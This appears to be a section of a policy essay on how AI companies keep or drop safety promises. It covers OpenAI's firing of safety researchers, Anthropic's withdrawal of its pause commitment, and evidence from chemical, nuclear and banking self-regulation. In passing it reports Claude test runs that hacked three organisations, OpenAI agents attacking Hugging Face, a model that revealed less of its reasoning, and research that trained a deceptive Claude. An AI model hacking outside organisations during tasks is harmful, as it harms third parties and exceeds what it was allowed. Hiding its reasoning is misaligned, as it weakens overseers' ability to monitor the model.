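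The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the story confused, and the company began looking for a leak. Security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help analyse the attack.

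OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said they generally kept employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

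The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, that this explanation was only spoken, and that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which leaves outsiders unsure what the problem was.

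Outsiders can learn almost nothing from OpenAI's silence on the details, because an employer using a pretext would keep quiet, but one with good grounds would often do the same for legal reasons. People therefore relied on the company's record. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, wrote that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, as he would expect given OpenAI's history. That history includes April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

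A poor record can reasonably make listeners doubt a company's new statement from the start, but it doesn't prove what happened in September. Two disputed dismissals are also weaker evidence against the company than two proven ones. If listeners treat each new accusation as confirmed because they believed the last one, a company's reputation can get worse without any new evidence.

OpenAI's later actions are more useful evidence. In a letter to its safety committees, the three asked the company to go ahead with outside evaluators, keep its models' reasoning readable and protect open discussion with other safety researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with all of this, though Mowshowitz pointed out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. But it also said in October that it would announce contracts with outside assessors within weeks, and in November it signed four, including one with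 METR. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back, but it went ahead with outside assessment.

The effect on the remaining staff may be harder to repair. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. The letter asked for written rules on how employees may work with such groups. OpenAI could publish them without revealing anything about the three, and outsiders could then check whether it followed the rules.

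### Anthropic and the frontier

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and had delayed releasing Claude partly for that reason. Some people took this, together with private conversations, as a promise never to sell the most advanced model available. A year later Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many tests. The investor Dustin Moskovitz then recalled Amodei telling him that Anthropic's policy was not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

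Anthropic had published no such commitment, and its reason for building advanced models was on record before the launch. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in July 2023 that the company believed leading on safety required more than theory and papers. One of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, was training a deceptive version of Claude to test whether standard methods could remove the deception. Deception of this kind is hard to study without a capable model. This explains why Anthropic would train such models, but not why it would sell them. Sales paid for the next models, and Anthropic let a flattering impression of its intentions stand for some time. It broke no promise by doing so, but its conduct is a reason to give little weight to commitments that a company has not written down.

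### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic wrote its next commitment into its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set danger thresholds for its models and the safeguards each one required. If the safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company removed that commitment on 24 February 2026, in the policy's third major version.

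Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a longer laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that later models would need. Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the strictest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

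An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that Anthropic no longer wanted to tie itself to the mast. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens, and the ropes would have been useless if he could have untied them when the singing started.

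Anthropic had partly said in advance what would change its policy. The October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without adequate protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. The reasons it gave in 2026 went well beyond that exception. There was new evidence, some of it from outside the company, such as RAND's finding, but it showed that the promise would be hard to keep, not that the danger had shrunk. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is, if anything, a reason to pause.

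The change also suited Anthropic's business, because it removed a possible obstacle to growth a few months before the company filed to go public. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). She thought the company had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary chatbot errors, fraud and malware.

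Two things count in Anthropic's favour. It withdrew the promise openly, before reaching the levels at which it expected to be unable to comply, rather than defining those levels so loosely that compliance was easy. It also replaced the promise with a policy that gives outsiders useful information, through regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review. One of METR's critical assessments in the autumn was of such a report. Outsiders therefore know more about Anthropic's models than before, but have less assurance about what the company will do if the risks turn out to be high.

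### From a conditional slowdown to a delay

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world might benefit from slower AI development, but only if companies slowed together. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, dismissed this as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. But the condition follows from Anthropic's February argument that the strongest safeguards would need collective action. An Anthropic spokesperson later asked for a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace their releases, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The word "lawful" matters because competition authorities might not allow rivals to coordinate a slowdown, as The Business Times noted.

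By September Amodei was more urgent, citing AI's growing ability to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face. The evidence did come before his call for a general slowdown. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several incidents from the summer, including Anthropic's admission on 30 July that a review of 141,000 test runs had found Claude hacking three organisations. But he made the call when Anthropic led the race and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market, according to Karpf, so a slowdown might have protected its lead.

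In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, but in November it delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals. The delay is smaller than the pause it had promised, and Anthropic decides when it ends. Still, a company's conduct is better evidence of its intentions when it goes further than its current promises than when it only matches them.

Anthropic had also told investors much the same thing. According to the blog Tech Trenches, the company's October share filing had already listed a training delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. Buyers could have sued over a false statement in the filing, so even the blog's sceptical author believed that something had been delayed. The author objected that Anthropic had presented the delay as a risk before the share sale and as a sign of leadership afterwards.

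The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day Amodei announced the delay does not show what investors thought of it. The shares closed 15.9% higher, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but index funds had to buy them that day because a major index was adding them.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that building it safely was impossible. He did not specify which results would convince him, so an observer could never say that the condition had been met and Anthropic had carried on regardless.

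### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, which declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the center's statement on extinction three years earlier. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signatories on the first day. There were more than 1,000 within a week, according to *AISN #86*, an issue of the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

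Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, set out the center's charges that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitment to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about self-improving AI rests on Anthropic's own share filing, which, Mint reported, described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about extinction in public and boasting to investors in private. But the filing is public and also lists the dangers. Amodei has also never hidden that Anthropic builds what it warns about. He argued in September that abandoning AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and that building it too fast would be reckless. People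 can reject that argument without thinking he contradicted himself. A contradiction would be much clearer if Anthropic sped up its work on self-improving AI after promising to slow it down.

Anthropic announced that it had dropped its commitment to pause. The evidence on lobbying is mixed. Mint reported that the center was referring to bills in California and New York. Anthropic tried to soften California's SB 1047, but it backed later laws in both states.

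The variety of signatories makes the statement more persuasive. They include Tegmark, who wants AI to slow down, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building it as fast as possible. But they may have signed for incompatible reasons. The statement accuses Anthropic both of racing and of lobbying for self-serving regulation, so a supporter of strict rules and an opponent of all rules could each agree with part of it. Some signatories, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, also have ties to other AI companies.

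The National reported that Anthropic did not immediately respond. Twelve days later, Amodei wrote that the company had made many mistakes, but that its record supported its strategy of showing rivals that caution can pay. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. His other objection, which does not depend on whether Anthropic has kept its promises, was that this strategy makes rivals race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety.

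### What experiments show about hypocrisy

*Corporate Hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009) reports three experiments on how people react when a company's words and actions conflict. Participants read about a fictional retailer that had announced high standards of social responsibility and had also behaved badly. They thought it more hypocritical when the announcement came before the bad behaviour than when it came after. In both orders the conflict made the company seem more hypocritical, so an announcement could do more harm than good.

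The other two experiments tested ways to reduce the damage. A vaguer promise did less harm when the bad behaviour came later. It also helped if the company had admitted beforehand that it might sometimes fall short.

Anthropic's history follows the more damaging order. It promised to pause in 2023 and dropped the promise in 2026, whereas OpenAI made many of its promises about outside evaluators after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On this evidence, people might see Anthropic as more hypocritical than OpenAI even if it behaved better. Anthropic's newer policy also resembles the remedies, since it sets public goals that the company describes as ambitious and non-binding, and promises to grade its own progress. That may be a more honest way to plan under uncertainty, but it would also protect Anthropic's image if the company did less.

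Another set of experiments, reported in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017) by Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand, found that people who condemn a bad act seem more virtuous, which may explain why others judge them so harshly when they turn out to do it themselves. Those who admitted that they sometimes did it were judged much less harshly. By this reasoning, an AI company that warns of a race should also admit that it is racing, as Amodei largely does.

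### The price of a broken public promise

Political scientists have measured how much public approval leaders lose when they go back on their word. In an experiment published in 2007, Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, either from the start or after threatening to use force. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that this increase was much smaller if the president explained that new information had changed his decision.

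Listeners therefore seem to apply one of the tests for a change of mind without prompting. That is sensible, but it gives leaders a reason to claim new information whether or not they have any. The February 2026 announcement would probably persuade them more than an unexplained withdrawal would, because it gave detailed reasons. Readers can check some of those reasons, such as RAND's report, but they have to take Anthropic's word for the ambiguous test results.

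A company also does not answer to voters. Nine months after dropping its commitment, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share sale on record. Investors may have disliked the change but bought shares anyway, or they may have welcomed it. Either way, any penalty was small enough that other companies have little reason to fear the same.

### The advantage of promising nothing

If people judge companies only by their broken promises, the company that promises least will look best. Suppose one company makes 20 safety promises and keeps 15, while another makes none. A critic can accuse the first of five breaches and the second of none, although the first has done 15 things for safety that the second may never have done. Each accusation of hypocrisy also gives other companies a reason to promise less, or to promise only what nobody can check.

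A fairer comparison would count what each company did and treat a refusal to make promises as information about that company. Anthropic's policy led it to build filters against chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the stricter safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic also claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. If that is right, the promise did some good before Anthropic weakened it, and the public would have been worse off had the company not made it for fear of later embarrassment.

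Observers should still count the withdrawal against Anthropic's next promise. A commitment to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had led to a single pause. It is reasonable to trust the company's promises about ordinary safeguards more than its promises to stop.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety procedures, so they can no longer protect their reputations by staying silent. They can still write vague procedures, though, and Wagner and colleagues' results suggest that these would be good for their image. To create a useful record, a law would also need to require measurable commitments and a public explanation whenever a company changed them.

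## What joining or refusing a safety coalition tells an observer

When several companies have the chance to make the same promise, outsiders can compare those that sign with those that do not. A safety coalition is a body or set of signatories through which companies make and manage shared commitments. The six signatories of the White House accord form a loose coalition.

People who praise a company for joining a coalition may mean that careful companies tend to join (selection) or that joining makes companies careful (effect). Suppose careful companies have 2 safety incidents a year and careless ones have 10. A coalition of 36 careful and 6 careless companies would average about 3 incidents per member. If 4 careful and 54 careless companies stayed outside, they would average more than 9. Members would have about a third as many incidents as outsiders, even if joining had not changed their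 behavior.

A customer who wants a safe supplier can rely on membership even if safer companies are simply more likely to join, since it doesn't matter to the customer why members are safer. A legislator who wants to push the remaining companies into the coalition needs evidence that joining makes companies safer. If it didn't, membership would grow without reducing the number of incidents.

### Why a club can attract companies with something to hide

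Economists would call such a coalition a club, because its members share a benefit that outsiders cannot have, in this case a good reputation that may reassure customers, regulators and juries. Every member benefits from that reputation no matter how little it contributes, so each is tempted to leave the hard work to the others.

A company gains by joining when

B > F + qL

where B is what the name is worth to the company, F is the cost of joining, q is the chance that somebody exposes it for breaking the rules, and L is what exposure would cost it. Suppose joining costs 1, and the name is worth 2 to a company with a good record (all the figures are invented). The name might be worth 5 to a company with a bad record, which has more lawsuits and protests to fear. If nobody checks, q is zero and both companies join, but the bad one gains 4 and the good one only 1. Now suppose inspectors have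 a 50% chance of exposing the bad company, at a cost to it of 10. It would pay 1 to join and expect to lose another 5, which is more than the name is worth, so it stays out. The good company has nothing to expose and still joins.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), gave several reasons companies with bad records might want to join a self-regulation program. After an accident, a company can point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Membership can also make good and bad companies look alike to outsiders. A more innocent reason is that the companies with the worst records have the most to learn from the others.

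### What a membership list shows

Suppose that 40 of 100 companies are careful and 60 are careless. A coalition offers a pledge that nobody checks, and 90% of the careful companies and 80% of the careless ones sign it. The coalition then has 36 careful and 48 careless members, while 4 careful and 12 careless companies stay out. An observer who began with a 40% belief that a company was careful should raise it to only 43% if the company joins, but lower it to 25% if it refuses. Refusal tells the observer more because careless companies are twice as likely as careful ones to refuse, while careful companies are only slightly more likely to join.

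Now suppose the coalition sends inspectors, and only 10% of careless companies still join. The shares become 86% and 7%, so joining and refusing are both very informative. The table adds two cases in which refusal means something different:

| Coalition | Careful companies that join | Careless companies that join | Careful share of members | Careful share of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked pledge | 90% | 80% | 43% | 25% |
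| Pledge with inspections | 90% | 10% | 86% | 7% |
| Inspections, but many careful companies have other reasons to refuse | 50% | 10% | 77% | 27% |
| Unchecked pledge that mainly attracts companies with something to hide | 60% | 80% | 33% | 57% |

Careful companies may refuse for several reasons. Their lawyers may worry that competition authorities will object to an agreement among rivals. A small company may be unable to afford the inspections, and half of the promises may not apply to one that only adapts other developers' models. If such reasons keep half of the careful companies out, refusal should lower an observer's belief that a company is careful from 40% to 27%, instead of to 7%. An observer who does not know why Microsoft's Nadella did not sign the White House accord should be slow to draw conclusions from it.

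If a safety pledge mainly attracts companies with something to hide, refusing to sign it is a good sign. Observers can't tell this from the pledge's wording alone, because it depends on which companies sign.

*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) sorts companies by both membership and conduct. Leaders join and do the work, while laggards join without doing it. Loners do the work on their own, and free riders do neither but benefit from the industry's better reputation. A membership list cannot separate leaders from laggards, or loners from free riders, so an observer has to look at what each company does. A company that refuses a pledge but publishes the same test results as the signatories is probably a loner, and its refusal should count very little against it.

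### Who joined the chemical industry's programme

Researchers have studied these questions most thoroughly in the American chemical industry. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes, observed that trade associations impose them in industries that people consider unsafe or untrustworthy. A safety coalition may therefore be stronger evidence that an industry has a bad reputation than that it has good intentions.

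Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for pollution. For instance, it required members to keep reducing waste, which a company could do by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress. When King and Lenox wrote their paper, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox studied about 1,500 companies with 3,606 plants, using the toxic emissions that the plants reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's total with what they would expect from its size and line of business. Large companies, well-known companies and those that made mostly chemicals were more likely to be members, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted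 more than expected and companies in dirtier parts of the industry were also more likely to be members, so membership was not a reliable sign of a clean company.

King and Lenox acknowledged that members might have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. If an AI coalition required its members to disclose every safety incident and outsiders did not have to, the members would likewise appear to have more incidents.

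### Did joining change the members?

King and Lenox found that members of the programme were improving more slowly than other companies. After 1990, improvement sped up in the rest of the industry but not among members. When King and Lenox followed each company over time instead of comparing members with non-members, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left during those years, so this second method had little data on the effect of membership. The whole industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half during the study, and a member could easily have presented this as the programme's achievement.

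Selection makes such results hard to interpret. Companies that joined may already have been struggling to cut pollution, and so would have improved slowly with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to avoid this problem by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. An earlier version of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. The pressure in New Jersey should not otherwise affect the Louisiana plant's emissions, so any change in them is more likely to be caused by the programme.

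Using differences of this kind among 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all the plants, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of normal progress. However, a company under pressure in New Jersey might move its dirtiest work to Louisiana, and the method would then wrongly attribute the added pollution there to the programme. Still, it is at least plausible that a company would make less effort to cut pollution once membership had protected it from critics.

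The same two economists got a more favourable result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which examined 2,963 plants over the same period. Members had fewer accidents, according to a summary of the study in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference, perhaps because other companies had caught up.

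Li and colleagues suggest that a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution because safe workplaces are in every company's own interest. An explosion can destroy the company's plant and kill its workers, but most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. By the same reasoning, an AI coalition could probably get its members to guard their valuable model weights more easily than it could get them to give up sales. If members kept their promises to guard the weights, that would be weak evidence that they would keep promises that reduce their sales.

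### What outside inspectors add

Members of Responsible Care had to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 of their plants and asked nine questions about these policies. According to Li and colleagues, 58% responded, and 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced peer reviews in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information. Telephoning members can therefore reveal more than a membership list, and anybody could test the signatories of an AI pledge in the same way.

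When Lenox's findings received attention again, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, members also had to have their management of health, safety and the environment independently certified, and to renew the certificate every three years.

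Critics had wanted this reform, so its results are disappointing. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' emissions with other companies' at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, before and after certification became compulsory, and found no statistically discernible effect on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

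A result like this counts against King's more hopeful account, although a small improvement from certification could have escaped notice. King, one of the programme's early critics, wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

Certifiers may have made so little difference because they approved management practices instead of measuring chimney emissions, and a careless company can have excellent paperwork. In the worked example, inspections make membership informative only because they keep out most careless companies, and an inspection that careless companies can pass would not do that. How much the White House accord's outside audits reveal will likewise depend on whether the auditors test the models or only read the procedures, and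 on what happens to a company that fails.

Certification can be useful even if it doesn't change any company's conduct. *The Informational Role of Voluntary Certification*, a study of Mexico's Clean Industry Program, found patterns consistent with a model in which regulators use companies' decisions to join when choosing where to send inspectors. If clean companies tend to seek certificates, inspectors can spend more of their time on the rest. This selection makes a programme's effect harder for researchers to measure, but it is what makes joining informative to these regulators. The study also found that some companies' share prices rose around the certification announcements.

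### Sharing a reputation with competitors

Well-run companies join safety coalitions, even though membership does little to improve conduct, partly because they share a reputation with their competitors. People who cannot tell good companies from bad ones tend to blame the whole industry when one company causes a disaster. Anthropic described this risk to its investors.

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured this shared reputation with share prices. They studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they looked at the shares of other companies with chemical operations, drawn from the 735 in the study. They estimated how each share would normally have moved with the market, then added up the differences from that estimate over the following days. If a share fell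 by 2% when the market's movement implied a fall of 1%, the abnormal loss was 1%.

Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, then became negligible after the programme began. An accident that injured an average number of employees cost the company responsible about 1.4%, so between Bhopal and the start of the programme, its competitors lost almost as much, in percentage terms, as it did.

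Barnett and King tested whether the change came from fading memories of Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain it. Responsible Care reduced the harm that an accident at a member's plant did to other companies in the industry, and it protected non-members from that harm as much as members.

This makes the motive for joining harder to explain, since a company could have had the protection without joining. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, a later study by Lenox, considers how such programmes survive when every member has a reason to leave. Its ten years of data on the chemical industry suggest that companies stay partly to keep a useful programme going. That explanation would fit the biggest companies best, because a programme could collapse without them and they would lose the most if it did. When a very large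 company joins, its size may be enough to explain the decision, so an observer should be careful about attributing it to conscience.

Barnett and King thought better communication was the more likely reason the industry had calmed investors, and they did not find that it had done so by becoming cleaner. Members gave thousands of plant tours and explained their precautions to local officials, and the association spent millions on advertising. The researchers did not measure how much any company communicated, but their account fits the studies that found no improvement in pollution. A coalition can therefore protect its members' reputation without protecting the public. If an AI coalition made investors less nervous about accidents, that would not show that accidents had become less likely.

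### The nuclear operators

A shared reputation can also lead companies to accept much stricter oversight. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. Barnett and King quote its founding chairman as saying that each licensed company was "a hostage of each other licensee".

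The institute can put pressure on its members through a regulator, which the chemical association could not do. According to King and Lenox, it has twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. The commission then made its own inspections, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Competition law often prevents companies from punishing one another directly, but they can report a dangerous member to an authority that can act.

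Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about the institute, judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It is hard to say how much the institute contributed to the improvement, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and there were no similar American operators outside the institute for comparison. When every company belongs, an observer also can't use membership to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Both are equally likely to be members, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the useful information is in the inspection reports.

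The same arrangement may not work for AI. King and Lenox pointed out that there were few nuclear operators, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the commission was ready to punish anyone who cheated. Frontier AI companies are also few, and they have similar reasons to fear one another's accidents. But they compete fiercely for customers and staff, and no agency licenses their models as the commission licenses reactors. Without such an agency, an inspector who finds a dangerous model can do little except tell the public, if the company allows it.

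### When members leave

A careful company may leave a coalition because careless members are damaging the coalition's reputation, but a careless one may leave because the rules have become a burden. King and Lenox studied the companies that left Responsible Care between 1991 and 1996 and found little evidence that clean companies were leaving. Those that left resembled those that stayed, and they were dirtier than non-members. The programme had hardly any enforcement, however, so these exits don't show what happens when careless members come under real pressure.

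The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is a more dramatic case. Banks formed it in April 2021 with United Nations support and promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. Republican state officials soon began investigating the largest American members. Texas also restricted public business with companies it accused of boycotting the oil industry, so membership could cost a bank money. On 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Goldman Sachs left the alliance. By 7 January 2025, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase had left too.

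These exits are weak evidence about which of the six banks cared most about the climate, because all six faced the same political and legal threat at the same time and all gave way. Observers would have learned much more from a bank that stayed despite that threat. The exits are better evidence about the coalition, whose largest American members would keep their joint promise only while doing so carried little risk.

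Several large Canadian banks also left in January, and HSBC and Barclays followed in the summer. The early exits may have caused the later ones, or banks under the same pressure might all have left anyway. These explanations are hard to separate in the American cases. Barclays gave better evidence of a chain reaction when it explained that most of the global banks had gone and that the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. Each departure had made the alliance's name less valuable and left the remaining members more exposed. In October 2025, the members voted to close the alliance.

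Environmental groups criticised the banks that left, but none of the American banks rejoined. Share prices are a poor guide to what investors thought of the departures. Barnett and King could measure the effect of chemical accidents on share prices because accidents happen at unpredictable times, and they excluded any that coincided with other important news about the company. The American banks chose when to leave, and did so within weeks of an election that had already raised bank shares sharply on hopes of lighter regulation. A rise in a bank's shares that December could therefore have had many causes.

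Several of the banks said they would keep their own climate targets. Checking a year later whether a company still publishes the same figures and meets the same targets is probably a better test of its exit than the announcement. If it does both, it has become one of Lenox's loners, and the public has lost only the pressure that members put on one another. If it has quietly dropped the targets, the coalition was probably restraining it more than it had seemed to.

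## How AI companies have kept, refused and partly signed collective commitments

Frontier companies have made four main collective commitments since 2023: promises to the White House, the membership rules of an association called the Frontier Model Forum, the commitments announced at a summit in Seoul, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Only the EU code has a regulator overseeing it. To check whether companies kept the other three, researchers have had to search public documents.

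### What each commitment requires

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangers, which developers call red-teaming
- share information about risks
- protect model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
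- mark AI-generated sound and pictures
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so, read strictly, it would never apply to a company whose models stayed below that level. The promises were to last until regulations covered the same issues. President Trump later rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, criticised the White House for creating no way to monitor the promises.

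Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association, in the same month. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's news page showed no newer members in September 2026. According to the Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of the membership requirements, members must publicly acknowledge AI's risks, disclose how they evaluate and reduce them, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. They must also commit money and take part for at least three years.

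All the Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that they had done so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the update did not specify which companies had shared what. The Forum has also helped its members commercially by coordinating the sharing of information about rivals that copy their models, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*.

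Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and the number later grew to 20. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves the full text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds, which was a stronger commitment than any in the White House promises.

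But the companies set their own thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have crossed them. The text also lets their approaches "evolve" if the companies publicly explain why. This applies to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one with the promise not to deploy. A company could therefore weaken that promise, publish its reasons and argue that it was still complying.

The EU code, which appeared in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies must obey the EU's AI Act, and signing is one way to show that they do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. The safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and requires companies, for example, to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The Act's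 duties began in August 2025. Under the timetable in Hill (2025), *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission's AI Office could enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Commitment | Main requirement | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
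|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Eight promises on testing, security and openness | Nobody officially | Criticism |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Safety reviews, disclosure and shared information | No public reports on individual members | Unclear |
| Seoul, 2024 | A published framework, and no models above its risk thresholds | Nobody officially | Criticism |
| EU code, 2025 | Documentation, a copyright policy, risk management and incident reports | EU AI Office | Possible fines under the AI Act |

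### How 16 companies scored on the White House promises

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights. They searched for evidence up to the end of 2024 and gave a company a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They disagreed on 117 at first, largely because the promises were vague, and the whole team settled those cases together.

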